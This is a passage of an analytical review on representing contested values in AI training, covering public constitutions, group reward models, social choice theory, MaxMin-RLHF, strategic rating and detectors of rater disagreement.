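The first and third tests closely match the definition of a contested question. For example, the dispute between the shopkeeper and the transport planner over takings would fail the third. The second test is narrower than the definition, since it would exclude a moral disagreement spread evenly across society. It is also the only test that group reward models can help with directly, because divergence between the models may show that a disagreement divides two populations.

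The same body has to draft both the main and the minority versions. Beltoft and colleagues worry that a separate body might write the minority versions worse, so that a group would lose the argument even though the document formally preserved its view. The drafting body also reviews contested provisions regularly, and can return one to settled status if the disagreement fades or promote a minority version to the main one. The constitution does not prescribe how a model should answer under a contested provision.

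If a constitution records the losing side, anyone can see when one constituency's views are the minority version in revision after revision, and can ask whether another group has captured the process. The public constitution's 75 principles don't allow this check, because they leave out the views that lost.

### What the simulation tested

So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee made up half of developers, over 100 rounds. Some of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith. They proposed harmful provisions in a "capture" attack, and in a "dilution" attack they sent the committee many false claims by marking every provision they reviewed as contested.

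A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the constitution were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed with up to 55% of citizens acting in bad faith under capture, and up to 80% under dilution. But averaged over all levels of bad faith, the committee recognised only 46% of genuine disputes under dilution, compared with 83% under capture, mainly because false claims filled its queue.

The apparent resistance to capture comes largely from the developers, whom the simulation assumes to be honest, so it would not reassure a public that distrusts them. The researchers also tested a mixture of the two attacks with at least three-quarters of citizens acting in bad faith. The median share of harmless provisions was 100% when developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58% when they held half, and zero when they held a quarter.

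The simulation also provides little evidence about whether a committee can recognise a contested provision. It fixes in advance whether each disagreement is genuine and gives each honest member a 90% chance of judging it correctly. If members' errors are independent, a majority of 50 honest members will almost never be wrong. But real members could share a blind spot, for example if none of them had ever depended on a car. The simulation has no separate constituencies, so it cannot test whether a disagreement belongs to one. The researchers also did not train a model on any resulting constitution.

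It does expose a capacity problem. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and new proposals alone filled that quota. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end. A real committee would need a way to decide which disputes to hear first, and disagreement between group reward models could help.

### Coverage of new prompts

Group reward models can score any new prompt, but a constitution covers a prompt only if someone, or more likely an AI model, connects the prompt to the right provision. For example, no principle in the public constitution mentions car-free streets. A contested provision on the common good and individual liberty would apply, but a model might miss the connection, or might apply the provision to almost every question about public policy.

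Agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about cases. Two residents may both want a chatbot to treat everyone equally well, yet disagree about whether equal treatment requires exemptions for people who cannot walk far. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that participants could judge particular answers as well as general rules. Group reward models already have this advantage because they score particular answers.

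Written principles have the advantage on questions that rarely come up in ordinary preference data. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons raters gave for preferring particular answers with the values people listed when asked how AI should behave in general. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons and 10.7% of the general statements, and words related to fairness in 0.7% and 11.5%. The researchers suggest that people rarely mention a value when the model they are rating already respects it. Group reward models trained on comparisons of ordinary answers may learn little about a dispute that those answers rarely raise.

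### Transparency and cost

Readers can inspect the text of a constitution, but they may not be able to inspect the decisions behind it. Huang and colleagues had to merge similar statements, reword them as instructions and choose a cut-off, all of which affected the result. They published their data and explained these decisions, so outsiders can challenge them. Some principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities," are also too vague to reveal much. And readers still can't tell from the constitution whether the trained model follows it. Group reward models are harder to read, but developers can test their predictions against the choices of people from each population.

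Voting on statements requires fairly little data. The Polis participants cast 38,252 votes, about a tenth of the 382,500 ratings in the study that compared African American, LGBTQ and control raters. But the three tests for a contested provision require deliberation, which takes far more of each person's time than voting. Training is also difficult. Anthropic found Constitutional AI more complicated than expected, and the team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers. A city council or a citizens' group would probably need a developer's cooperation to put its constitution into practice.

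### Legitimacy

The best argument for the written approach is probably that people who vote on a constitution know they are helping to set rules, and Anthropic told its participants so. Raters who supply data for a group reward model only compare answers, and they may never learn that a developer has used their choices to represent drivers or people without a car, or to decide which questions are contested.

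The strength of the argument depends on what power participants really have. Huang and colleagues' participants could not vote on the cut-off or the final wording. OpenAI's participants did not review the changes the company drew from their answers. *Beyond Preferences* describes using a language model to write principles from people's reasons, and Bell and colleagues warn that such principles are only candidates until the people concerned have discussed and approved them. Beltoft and colleagues place most public input of this kind at the level of "tokenism", a term from research on citizen participation for consultation that those in power can ignore. They add that somebody must design the process, including who may take part, before it has any democratic authority.

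The living-constitution proposal would also give a minority more power than it had in the 2023 process. In that process, group-aware consensus let the smaller opinion group block principles that most participants supported, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to describe it as a kind of majority rule. But the group could only block principles. Under the proposal, it could also have its own version written into the document, with the same standing as the majority's.

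## The social-choice critique of combining group scores

Group-aware consensus, which gave the smaller opinion group a near-veto over the public constitution, is one of many rules for turning people's preferences into a single decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. It began with elections, where the same ballots can produce different winners under different rules, and researchers now apply it to reward models.

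A threshold on divergence is also a rule for combining ratings, because it uses many people's ratings to decide whether the chatbot answers a question as usual or treats it as contested. A high threshold lets the majority's favourite answer stand unless the opposition is large and firm. A low threshold lets a small group replace that answer with a balanced one. More data cannot show which threshold is right, because the choice depends on how much influence each group should have. According to the social-choice critique, a divergence score therefore cannot be a neutral measurement.

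### How the grouping changes the score

Suppose ten populations of equal size compare answer A, which recommends a broad expansion of car-free streets, with answer B, which recommends keeping current access. The score gap, r(A) − r(B), is +1 in nine populations and −1 in the tenth. The average gap is 0.8, and the variance between populations is 0.36.

If the developer merges the nine populations that agree and trains one model on all their ratings, two populations remain. One has a gap of +1 and the other has a gap of −1, so the average is zero and the variance is 1. Though nobody changed their mind, the variance has almost tripled and the divergence has risen from 0.06 to 0.16 bits.

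Weighting each population by its size removes this effect. If a share w of the public has a gap of −1 and everyone else has a gap of +1, the weighted variance is

4 × w × (1 − w)

With w = 0.1, the variance is 0.36 however the developer divides the other 90%. But the formula gives small minorities little influence. If only 5% of the public dissents, the variance is 0.19, so a threshold of 0.3 would miss their dissent.

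Population weights don't help if the developer merges people who disagree. The last row of the table merges the dissenting population with one of the other nine, so the merged population has an average gap of zero.

| Populations | Variance, equal weights | Variance, population weights | Largest gap between two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at +1, one at −1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2 |
| The nine merged | 1.00 | 0.36 | 2 |
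| Dissenters merged with one of the nine | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1 |

A developer might want to give a minority more weight than its size warrants. If the developer weights groups, for example by the square root of their size, merging or splitting them changes the score again. To avoid this, the developer has to weight individual people instead. Counting each member of the dissenting 5% five times would raise the variance from 0.19 to 0.66 regardless of how the developer divided each camp, but someone would have to decide which people receive the extra weight.

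Measuring disagreement by the largest gap between any two populations requires no weights and would detect even a tiny dissenting group. However, the most extreme population would then determine whether each question is flagged, and dividing the public more finely would tend to produce more extreme populations.

### Arrow's theorem

The most famous result in social choice theory comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 asked whether any rule for combining rankings could meet four modest conditions:

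- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the result does too.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

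An example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose 23 residents rank three street plans.

| Residents | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so every plan loses to another. Three established voting rules each choose a different winner:

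- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B, which leaves B in first place.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes has to give up the fourth condition, which means that people's views of C must sometimes affect the order of A and B.

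Another way to handle a cycle is to choose a lottery instead of a winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. For the street plans, the probabilities are 27% for A, 64% for B and 9% for C. The spread shows that majority preferences conflict, but it would be a poor signal of contested questions, because if 51% of people prefer one answer to the only alternative, the lottery gives that answer a probability of 100%.

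Arrow's theorem applies when a developer uses group scores to rank three or more answers. A flag only indicates whether a question looks contested, so the theorem does not directly apply to it and does not prove that a fair flag is impossible.

### The Borda count inside a reward model

Developers who pool everyone's ratings are implicitly using a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one drawn at random from the candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score.

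The example has three answers. Answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the other 40%. Answer B has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the other 10%. Answer C has a value of 2 for everyone. The 10% who value B at 1 are among the 40% who value A at 0.

| Answer | Average value | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
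| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

The Borda count here includes a comparison of each answer with itself, which counts as 50%. A has the highest average value, and majorities prefer it to both B and C. B still has the highest Borda count, because almost everyone prefers it to C. A reward model fitted to these percentages would score B about 0.15 points above A. If raters had compared only A and B, the model would have scored A higher, so adding C reverses the order of A and B, which Arrow's fourth condition rules out.

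Developers often reduce the ratings for each pair to a majority vote before training, which changes the voting rule the reward model follows. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues explains that the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A would come first with two wins. This data-cleaning step can therefore change which answer a chatbot learns to give.

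The survey describes the Borda count as favouring compromises that few people strongly oppose. Its critics object that it rewards blandness.

The Borda result also matters for flagging contested questions, because each group's reward model pools its members' ratings. Suppose the raters in the example form one population. In a second population, 60% rank the answers A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A. In each population, 60% prefer A to B. But the first population's model predicts that 46% prefer A, and the second's predicts 63%. The divergence between these predictions is only about 0.02 bits, but the models rank A and B in opposite orders even though the two populations agree about them. A developer should therefore check a group's predicted preferences against its members' actual choices on the same pair.

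A related weakness, according to the survey, is that adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the scores of other answers. A chatbot can easily produce many paraphrases of one recommendation. The proposed remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so paraphrases share weight instead of each counting in full.

Developers could adapt this remedy for flagging contested questions. In the earlier example, seven of eight candidate answers supported car-free streets, and the average divergence over pairs was only 0.18 bits. If the seven similar answers share half the total weight, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its answers' weights, the average rises to 0.50 bits, close to the 0.48 for a set with two answers on each side. Someone still has to decide when two answers are similar enough to share weight.

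### Axioms for reward models

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two:

- Pareto optimality requires that, if every rater prefers A to B, the reward model scores A higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the model can represent that ranking, the model produces it.

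Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which multiply each of an answer's fixed numerical features by a learned weight and add up the results. A reward model has this form if developers freeze the underlying language model and train only the output layer. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry penalty, or any of a broad class of similar penalties, can violate both axioms. In some cases, every rater prefers one of two answers, but the trained model scores the other higher.

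This can happen because one set of weights has to fit every comparison. If many comparisons depend on one combination of features, the model can reduce its total penalty by fitting those well and misranking a pair on which everyone agrees. A model that could score each answer independently would not face this trade-off. The 2026 survey cites later work that extends the failure of Pareto optimality to more flexible models. These results prove that failures can occur but do not show how often they occur in practice.

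Ge and colleagues also show that using only majority preferences does not solve the problem, because every linear rule that does so violates Pareto optimality. Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, meets both axioms. It considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the answer with the best Copeland score first if possible, then fills the remaining places in the same way.

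*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them, but never a unanimous one. The resulting reward function satisfies both axioms and ranks an answer first if it beats every other answer by a majority.

These axioms concern rankings, so they do not determine when a developer should flag a question, but they can affect a flag indirectly. For example, if everyone in every population prefers A to B, but one population's model wrongly scores B higher, the models will diverge on a question that nobody disputes.

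### Strategic disagreement

The examples so far assume that people rate answers honestly, but raters who know how a developer will use their ratings may have a reason not to. In the three-answer example, B, the compromise, wins under the Borda count even though 60% of raters put A first. Suppose a third of A's supporters dishonestly rank B last to help A win. The recorded share preferring B to C falls from 90% to 70%, B's Borda count falls to 0.53, and A wins with 0.57.

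A flag creates similar incentives. Suppose a pooled model scores answer A, which recommends car-free streets, above answer B, and the chatbot will give A unless the divergence exceeds a threshold. Drivers mildly prefer B, so they choose A 40% of the time when they rate honestly. The table compares their honest ratings with two forms of misreporting.

| Ratings | People without a car choosing A | Drivers choosing A | Divergence (bits) |
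|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 40% | 0.12 |
| Drivers exaggerate | 80% | 5% | 0.48 |
| People without a car understate | 55% | 40% | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.3, honest ratings would not trigger a flag. But if the drivers almost always choose B, the question is flagged as contested and the chatbot gives a balanced answer, which they prefer to a recommendation for car-free streets. With a threshold of 0.1, people without a car have the opposite incentive. They can understate their support for A to hide the dispute and prevent a balanced answer. If they make up 80% of the public, the pooled share choosing A is still 52%, so the chatbot still recommends A.

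One rater among thousands has little influence, so the main danger is coordination. An organised campaign could encourage its members to exaggerate their ratings, or to sign up as raters for a small population whose model depends on only a few dozen people.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It covers rules that choose one winner without using chance, have at least three possible winners and let people rank them in any order. Every such rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a person gain by misreporting their ranking.

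The theorem does not apply to a flag on its own, because a flag has only two outcomes. If residents voted directly on whether a chatbot should treat car-free streets as contested, nobody would have a reason to lie in a majority vote. But raters in the proposed procedure compare answers, and the table shows that they can gain by misreporting. The complete system also has more than two outcomes, since the chatbot might recommend A, recommend B, give a balanced answer or defer. If raters can rank those outcomes in any order, the theorem applies to the whole system.

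Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the theorem to study chatbot training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit to the raters. They also show that a single dishonest rater can ruin one existing method's results by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no rater actually cares about.

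One partial remedy is to train a separate linear model for each rater and use the median weight for each feature. A rater whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. Under extra assumptions, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more data. But the median offers little protection against coordination, because it shifts when most members of a population exaggerate together.

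*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less pessimistic result by restricting the kinds of preferences people can have. Its method reduces each person's preference between two answers to a vote for one of them, so exaggerating the preference's strength has no effect. The method is strategyproof, meaning that raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, if another vote for an answer never makes the chatbot less likely to choose it. Pooled training meets this condition if raters choose consistently and the chatbot picks answers in proportion to the votes. The warning from Siththaranjan and colleagues concerns a system that always picks the answer with the highest score.

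A divergence threshold does not meet the condition. In the table, raising support for A among people without a car from 55% to 80% increases the divergence from 0.02 to 0.12 bits. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the added support for A would stop the chatbot from recommending A.

Developers could reduce strategic rating by not telling raters what their choices are for, but that would worsen the problem of legitimacy.

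### Training for the worst-served group

Group reward models don't have to produce a flag. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use them to train one chatbot that serves the least satisfied group as well as possible. It aims to maximise

the lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the starting chatbot

where β controls how far training can change the chatbot's behaviour.

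Developers do not need to know raters' groups to use the method, but they do need to know which choices came from the same rater. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of the chatbot's training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to increase that reward.

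In a first experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training with GPT-2 produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, concise ones.

A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 imitating the raters. When the two groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often each trained chatbot's answers beat the starting model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

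| Training method | Win rate for the first group | Win rate for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The setup suggests that MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is a fairer comparison than the last row, against which the second group's improvement looks large. Against the middle row, the gains are only 1.4 and 4.3 percentage points. Each comparison used 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so differences that small could easily be chance. The raters were also simulated and fell into two clear camps, which makes grouping them much easier than grouping the public.

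A deeper objection is that separately trained reward models do not share a zero point, so asking which group has the lowest reward may be meaningless. Suppose two group models give these scores:

| Answer | Drivers' score | Score from people without a car | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand car-free streets | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Keep current access | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced answer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

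The balanced answer has the highest minimum score across the groups. Subtracting ten from every score in the drivers' model would not change the choices it predicts, but drivers would then appear to be the worst-served group whatever the chatbot said, and the method would recommend keeping current access. Developers could set each group's average score for the starting chatbot to zero, but a group whose scores happened to cover a wider range could still have too much influence.

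MaxMin-RLHF is also sensitive to how developers divide the public into groups. A tiny group can control the result if it has its own reward model, but it can lose all protection if developers merge it with a larger group. Halpern and colleagues, who trained pairwise calibrated sets of reward functions, suggest removing functions that disagree with the population unusually often. A similar filter would stop a fringe group from controlling the chatbot, but might also remove the minority that the method is meant to protect. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

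Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a less extreme rule, which maximises total benefit while keeping every person or group above a minimum level. Raising that minimum as high as possible gives the same protection as MaxMin-RLHF. They tested the rule on preferences from 2,387 raters of chatbot answers, measuring benefit against a random choice between two answers. Pooled training left some people worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum kept anyone from falling below it but reduced the average benefit, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences lowered the average a lot.

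*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* credits methods such as MaxMin-RLHF with making the rule for combining preferences more explicit. On the question of car-free streets, MaxMin-RLHF might lead to a balanced answer without a flag, as in the table before the change of zero point. But it only determines the chatbot's behaviour, and does not show the developer that a question is contested or when an assistant should pass a decision to a city council.

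### How supporters could respond

Supporters of flagging can reply that a flag requires less of group scores than a ranking does, because it only has to signal that people may disagree, not identify the best answer for society. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that even a chatbot whose answers reflect many views overall may simply agree with each user, so it should bring up relevant disagreement within the conversation. A flag could prompt the chatbot to do that.

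This reply addresses Arrow's theorem but not the choice of threshold. If the system misses a dispute, the chatbot may give only the majority's answer, which mostly harms the minority. If the system flags a question unnecessarily, the chatbot withholds a clear answer that most people wanted.

One response to the partition problem is to divide the public in several ways and report the divergence for each. A developer could show that drivers and people without a car disagree on a question, but that young and old people do not. Combining several results into one flag is harder. Suppose there are 20 unrelated ways to divide the public, and each one's score exceeds the threshold by chance on 5% of uncontested questions. Flagging every question with at least one score above the threshold would then flag 64% of uncontested questions. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real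 disputes.

A public body could choose the populations, weights and threshold. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on research into citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected by an AI system elect representatives to give feedback. A city's residents might decide, for example, that people with limited mobility should count for more on questions about street access. This would still be a value judgement, but residents could debate it openly and change it later.

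Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights holds power, and they leave open who that should be. They also point out that ordinary pooled training already weights groups through its choice of raters. A developer who abandons group models to avoid choosing weights will therefore still be using weights, probably without having examined them.

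## Do these signals find contested questions?

Weights and thresholds matter only if the underlying signal responds to conflicts of value rather than to answer length, unclear prompts or the model's mistakes. Researchers have tested several signals against disagreement between human raters, which is easier to measure than conflict over values. Some did no better than chance, and the better ones partly detected style.

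### How to score a detector

Most of these tests measure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive case, such as a contested question, than to a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that tends to rank negative cases above positive ones gets less than 0.5.

Suppose the divergence is 0.71, 0.28 and 0.03 bits on three contested questions, and 0.14, 0.02 and 0 bits on three uncontested ones. Pairing each contested question with each uncontested one gives nine pairs. The contested question has the higher divergence in every pair except 0.03 against 0.14, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

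The AUROC does not depend on how common contested questions are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the next table, 50 of 1,000 prompts are contested, and the developer chooses a threshold that flags 10% of the other 950. The figures assume that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of prompt.

| AUROC | Contested prompts flagged | Uncontested prompts flagged | Correct flags |
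|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.65 | 12 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.75 | 19 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.90 | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | about 1 in 4 |

### What divides raters in ordinary preference data

*Diverging Preferences*, published in 2025, provides the most direct evidence about why people disagree over chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets whose prompts came mostly from real users.

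| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters' task | Pick an answer or a tie, and say whether the preference is slight or significant | Score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |

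A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
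| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

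The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

Some disagreements over safety probably reflect values, since people weigh a user's freedom against possible harm differently. But the four kinds of refusal together account for at most 8% of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2. A detector could therefore do well on these datasets by finding pairs that differ in style, so its AUROC would be weak evidence of whether it can find contested questions.

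Some splits hardly count as disagreements. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined 150 pairs from six datasets and found that in 26 the two answers were paraphrases of each other. A rater who has to pick one may choose almost at random. However, an existing reward model's predictions correlated with estimates of public preference about as well on paraphrases (0.63) as on other pairs (0.64).

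Raters may also choose different answers while considering both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged each answer separately. There were 107 prompts with three answers each, and three participants rated the answers to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. This is partly because the raters were lenient, accepting 65% of all answers. If each rater had independently accepted each answer with a 65% probability, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. Still, making participants choose between two answers they found acceptable would have recorded a conflict they did not report.

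### Single scores and predicted spreads

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models could pick out pairs of answers on which raters had strong opposing preferences. They used 500 new pairs from each dataset. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a sign that raters were divided. For distributional models, which predict a spread of scores, they also used the width of the spread or the probability of extreme scores.

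| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| New method that predicts the share of raters giving each score | – | 0.65 |

Every ordinary model did slightly worse than chance, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest AUROC. The average gaps from one HelpSteer2 model suggest that this happened because a small gap was a better sign of indifference among raters than of division. The gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a preference, 1.34 when they had strong opposing preferences, and 0.86 when most of them rated the answers equally.

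The new mean-and-variance method learned from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences, which the older one ignored. It treated a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie and one of at least 1.5 points as a significant preference. Unlike plain pairwise choices, these fixed cut-offs give the spread a definite scale, which may partly explain the improvement in detection. The new method was no less accurate than the best ordinary model at predicting raters' choices on MultiPref (66.4% compared with 66.3%).

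An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest. In the example with 1,000 prompts, about one flag in nine would be correct, and in this experiment "correct" means only that raters disagreed. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer distributional model that can predict several separate peaks of opinion. On examples from the same two datasets, it predicted several peaks more often when raters disagreed more, but the disagreements in those examples also mix values with style.

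The results look more promising for the highest-scoring prompts. Zhang and colleagues applied their HelpSteer2 detector to WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For each prompt, they averaged the detector's scores over answers from five leading chatbots, then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. For 21 of these prompts (42%), some chatbots complied and others refused. Eight of the 50 (16%) were underspecified.

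Even refusals have different causes, as the three top-ranked prompts show. One user wanted the height, hair colour and clothing of a person in a photograph, which raises a question of privacy. Another wanted a violent, flirtatious story about two video-game characters. The third wanted help with an integral in an image, and one chatbot attempted it while another replied that it could not view images. In this last case the chatbots differed in ability, and a balanced answer would not help the user.

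### How AI judges treated divided cases

Developers often use a language model to compare chatbots' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that a tie from such a judge, like a small score gap, was a sign of indifference among raters rather than disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 76% of the pairs on which raters had strong opposing preferences, 73% of those on which they agreed, and 43% of those that most raters called a tie.

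The judge also tended to favour compliance over refusal. When raters disagreed over a pair with one of each, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On the WildBench prompts, it preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases.

Clarifying questions also did poorly. On six of the underspecified WildBench prompts, a chatbot asked for clarification instead of answering and lost five times. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for clarifying questions. A developer who relied on this kind of judge could mistake appropriate deferral for poor performance.

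### Confidence and sub-questions

Another possible signal is a single model's confidence. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 142,658 public comments, using a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The dataset records the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and disagreement is greatest when that share is 50%. The task was to find the quarter of comments with the most disagreement.

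The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. The first asked whether it was toxic. Six asked about particular features: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. The last three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. Yadav calculated two signals from the answers:

uncertainty of the main answer = 1 − |2p − 1|

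uncertainty across sub-questions = average of h(p) over the six features

Here p is the model's probability of answering yes, and h is the entropy formula used for divergence. Both signals are highest when the probabilities are near 0.5.

One comment read "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". The model gave it a 96% probability of being toxic, so the first signal was only 0.08, but just 59% of raters considered it toxic. The model's predictions about which toxic features the comment had were much less certain, and the second signal reflected that uncertainty.

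Over the whole dataset, uncertainty about the main answer had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Uncertainty across the six sub-questions reached 0.75. A simple statistical model trained on the words in these comments reached 0.70 with its own confidence, so the failure was not common to all models.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in a different dataset. Five people had rated the severity of bullying in each of 9,553 Instagram comments, and the researchers called a comment contested if fewer than four of the five raters agreed on its severity. Using their model's uncertainty to detect these comments gave an AUROC of 0.54.

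Correcting the model's overconfidence brought its predicted shares much closer to the raters' actual shares, but its detection of contested comments stayed near chance. A model can match raters well on average without being more uncertain about the items that divide them. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore measures the two abilities separately.

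A model's confidence can sometimes indicate how much people agree. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared three language models on the BABE dataset. For two of them, people agreed more on items where the model's probabilities were more concentrated on one label. The third showed a weaker and less regular pattern, so a developer would have to test whether confidence is useful for the particular model and task.

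### Why avoiding costly errors needs a different signal

A moderation system may instead aim to send comments to human reviewers when an automatic decision would probably incur a large penalty. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for human review. The calculation uses the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic.

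| Raters who call it toxic | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Saving from human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | None |
| One in six | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | None |

Review reduces expected loss most when one rater in six calls a comment toxic, because leaving the comment up and removing it then have the same expected loss. When half the raters call it toxic, which is when they disagree most, removing it has no higher expected loss than reviewing it. Using a signal that finds the most divided comments therefore directs reviewers to the wrong comments for reducing expected loss.

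The ranking of the two signals therefore reversed. Yadav gave each signal a single score covering different amounts of human review, where lower is better. The model's uncertainty about its main answer scored 0.504. Its uncertainty across sub-questions scored 0.542, hardly better than the 0.546 for a random choice. Perfect knowledge of the raters' shares would have scored 0.417.

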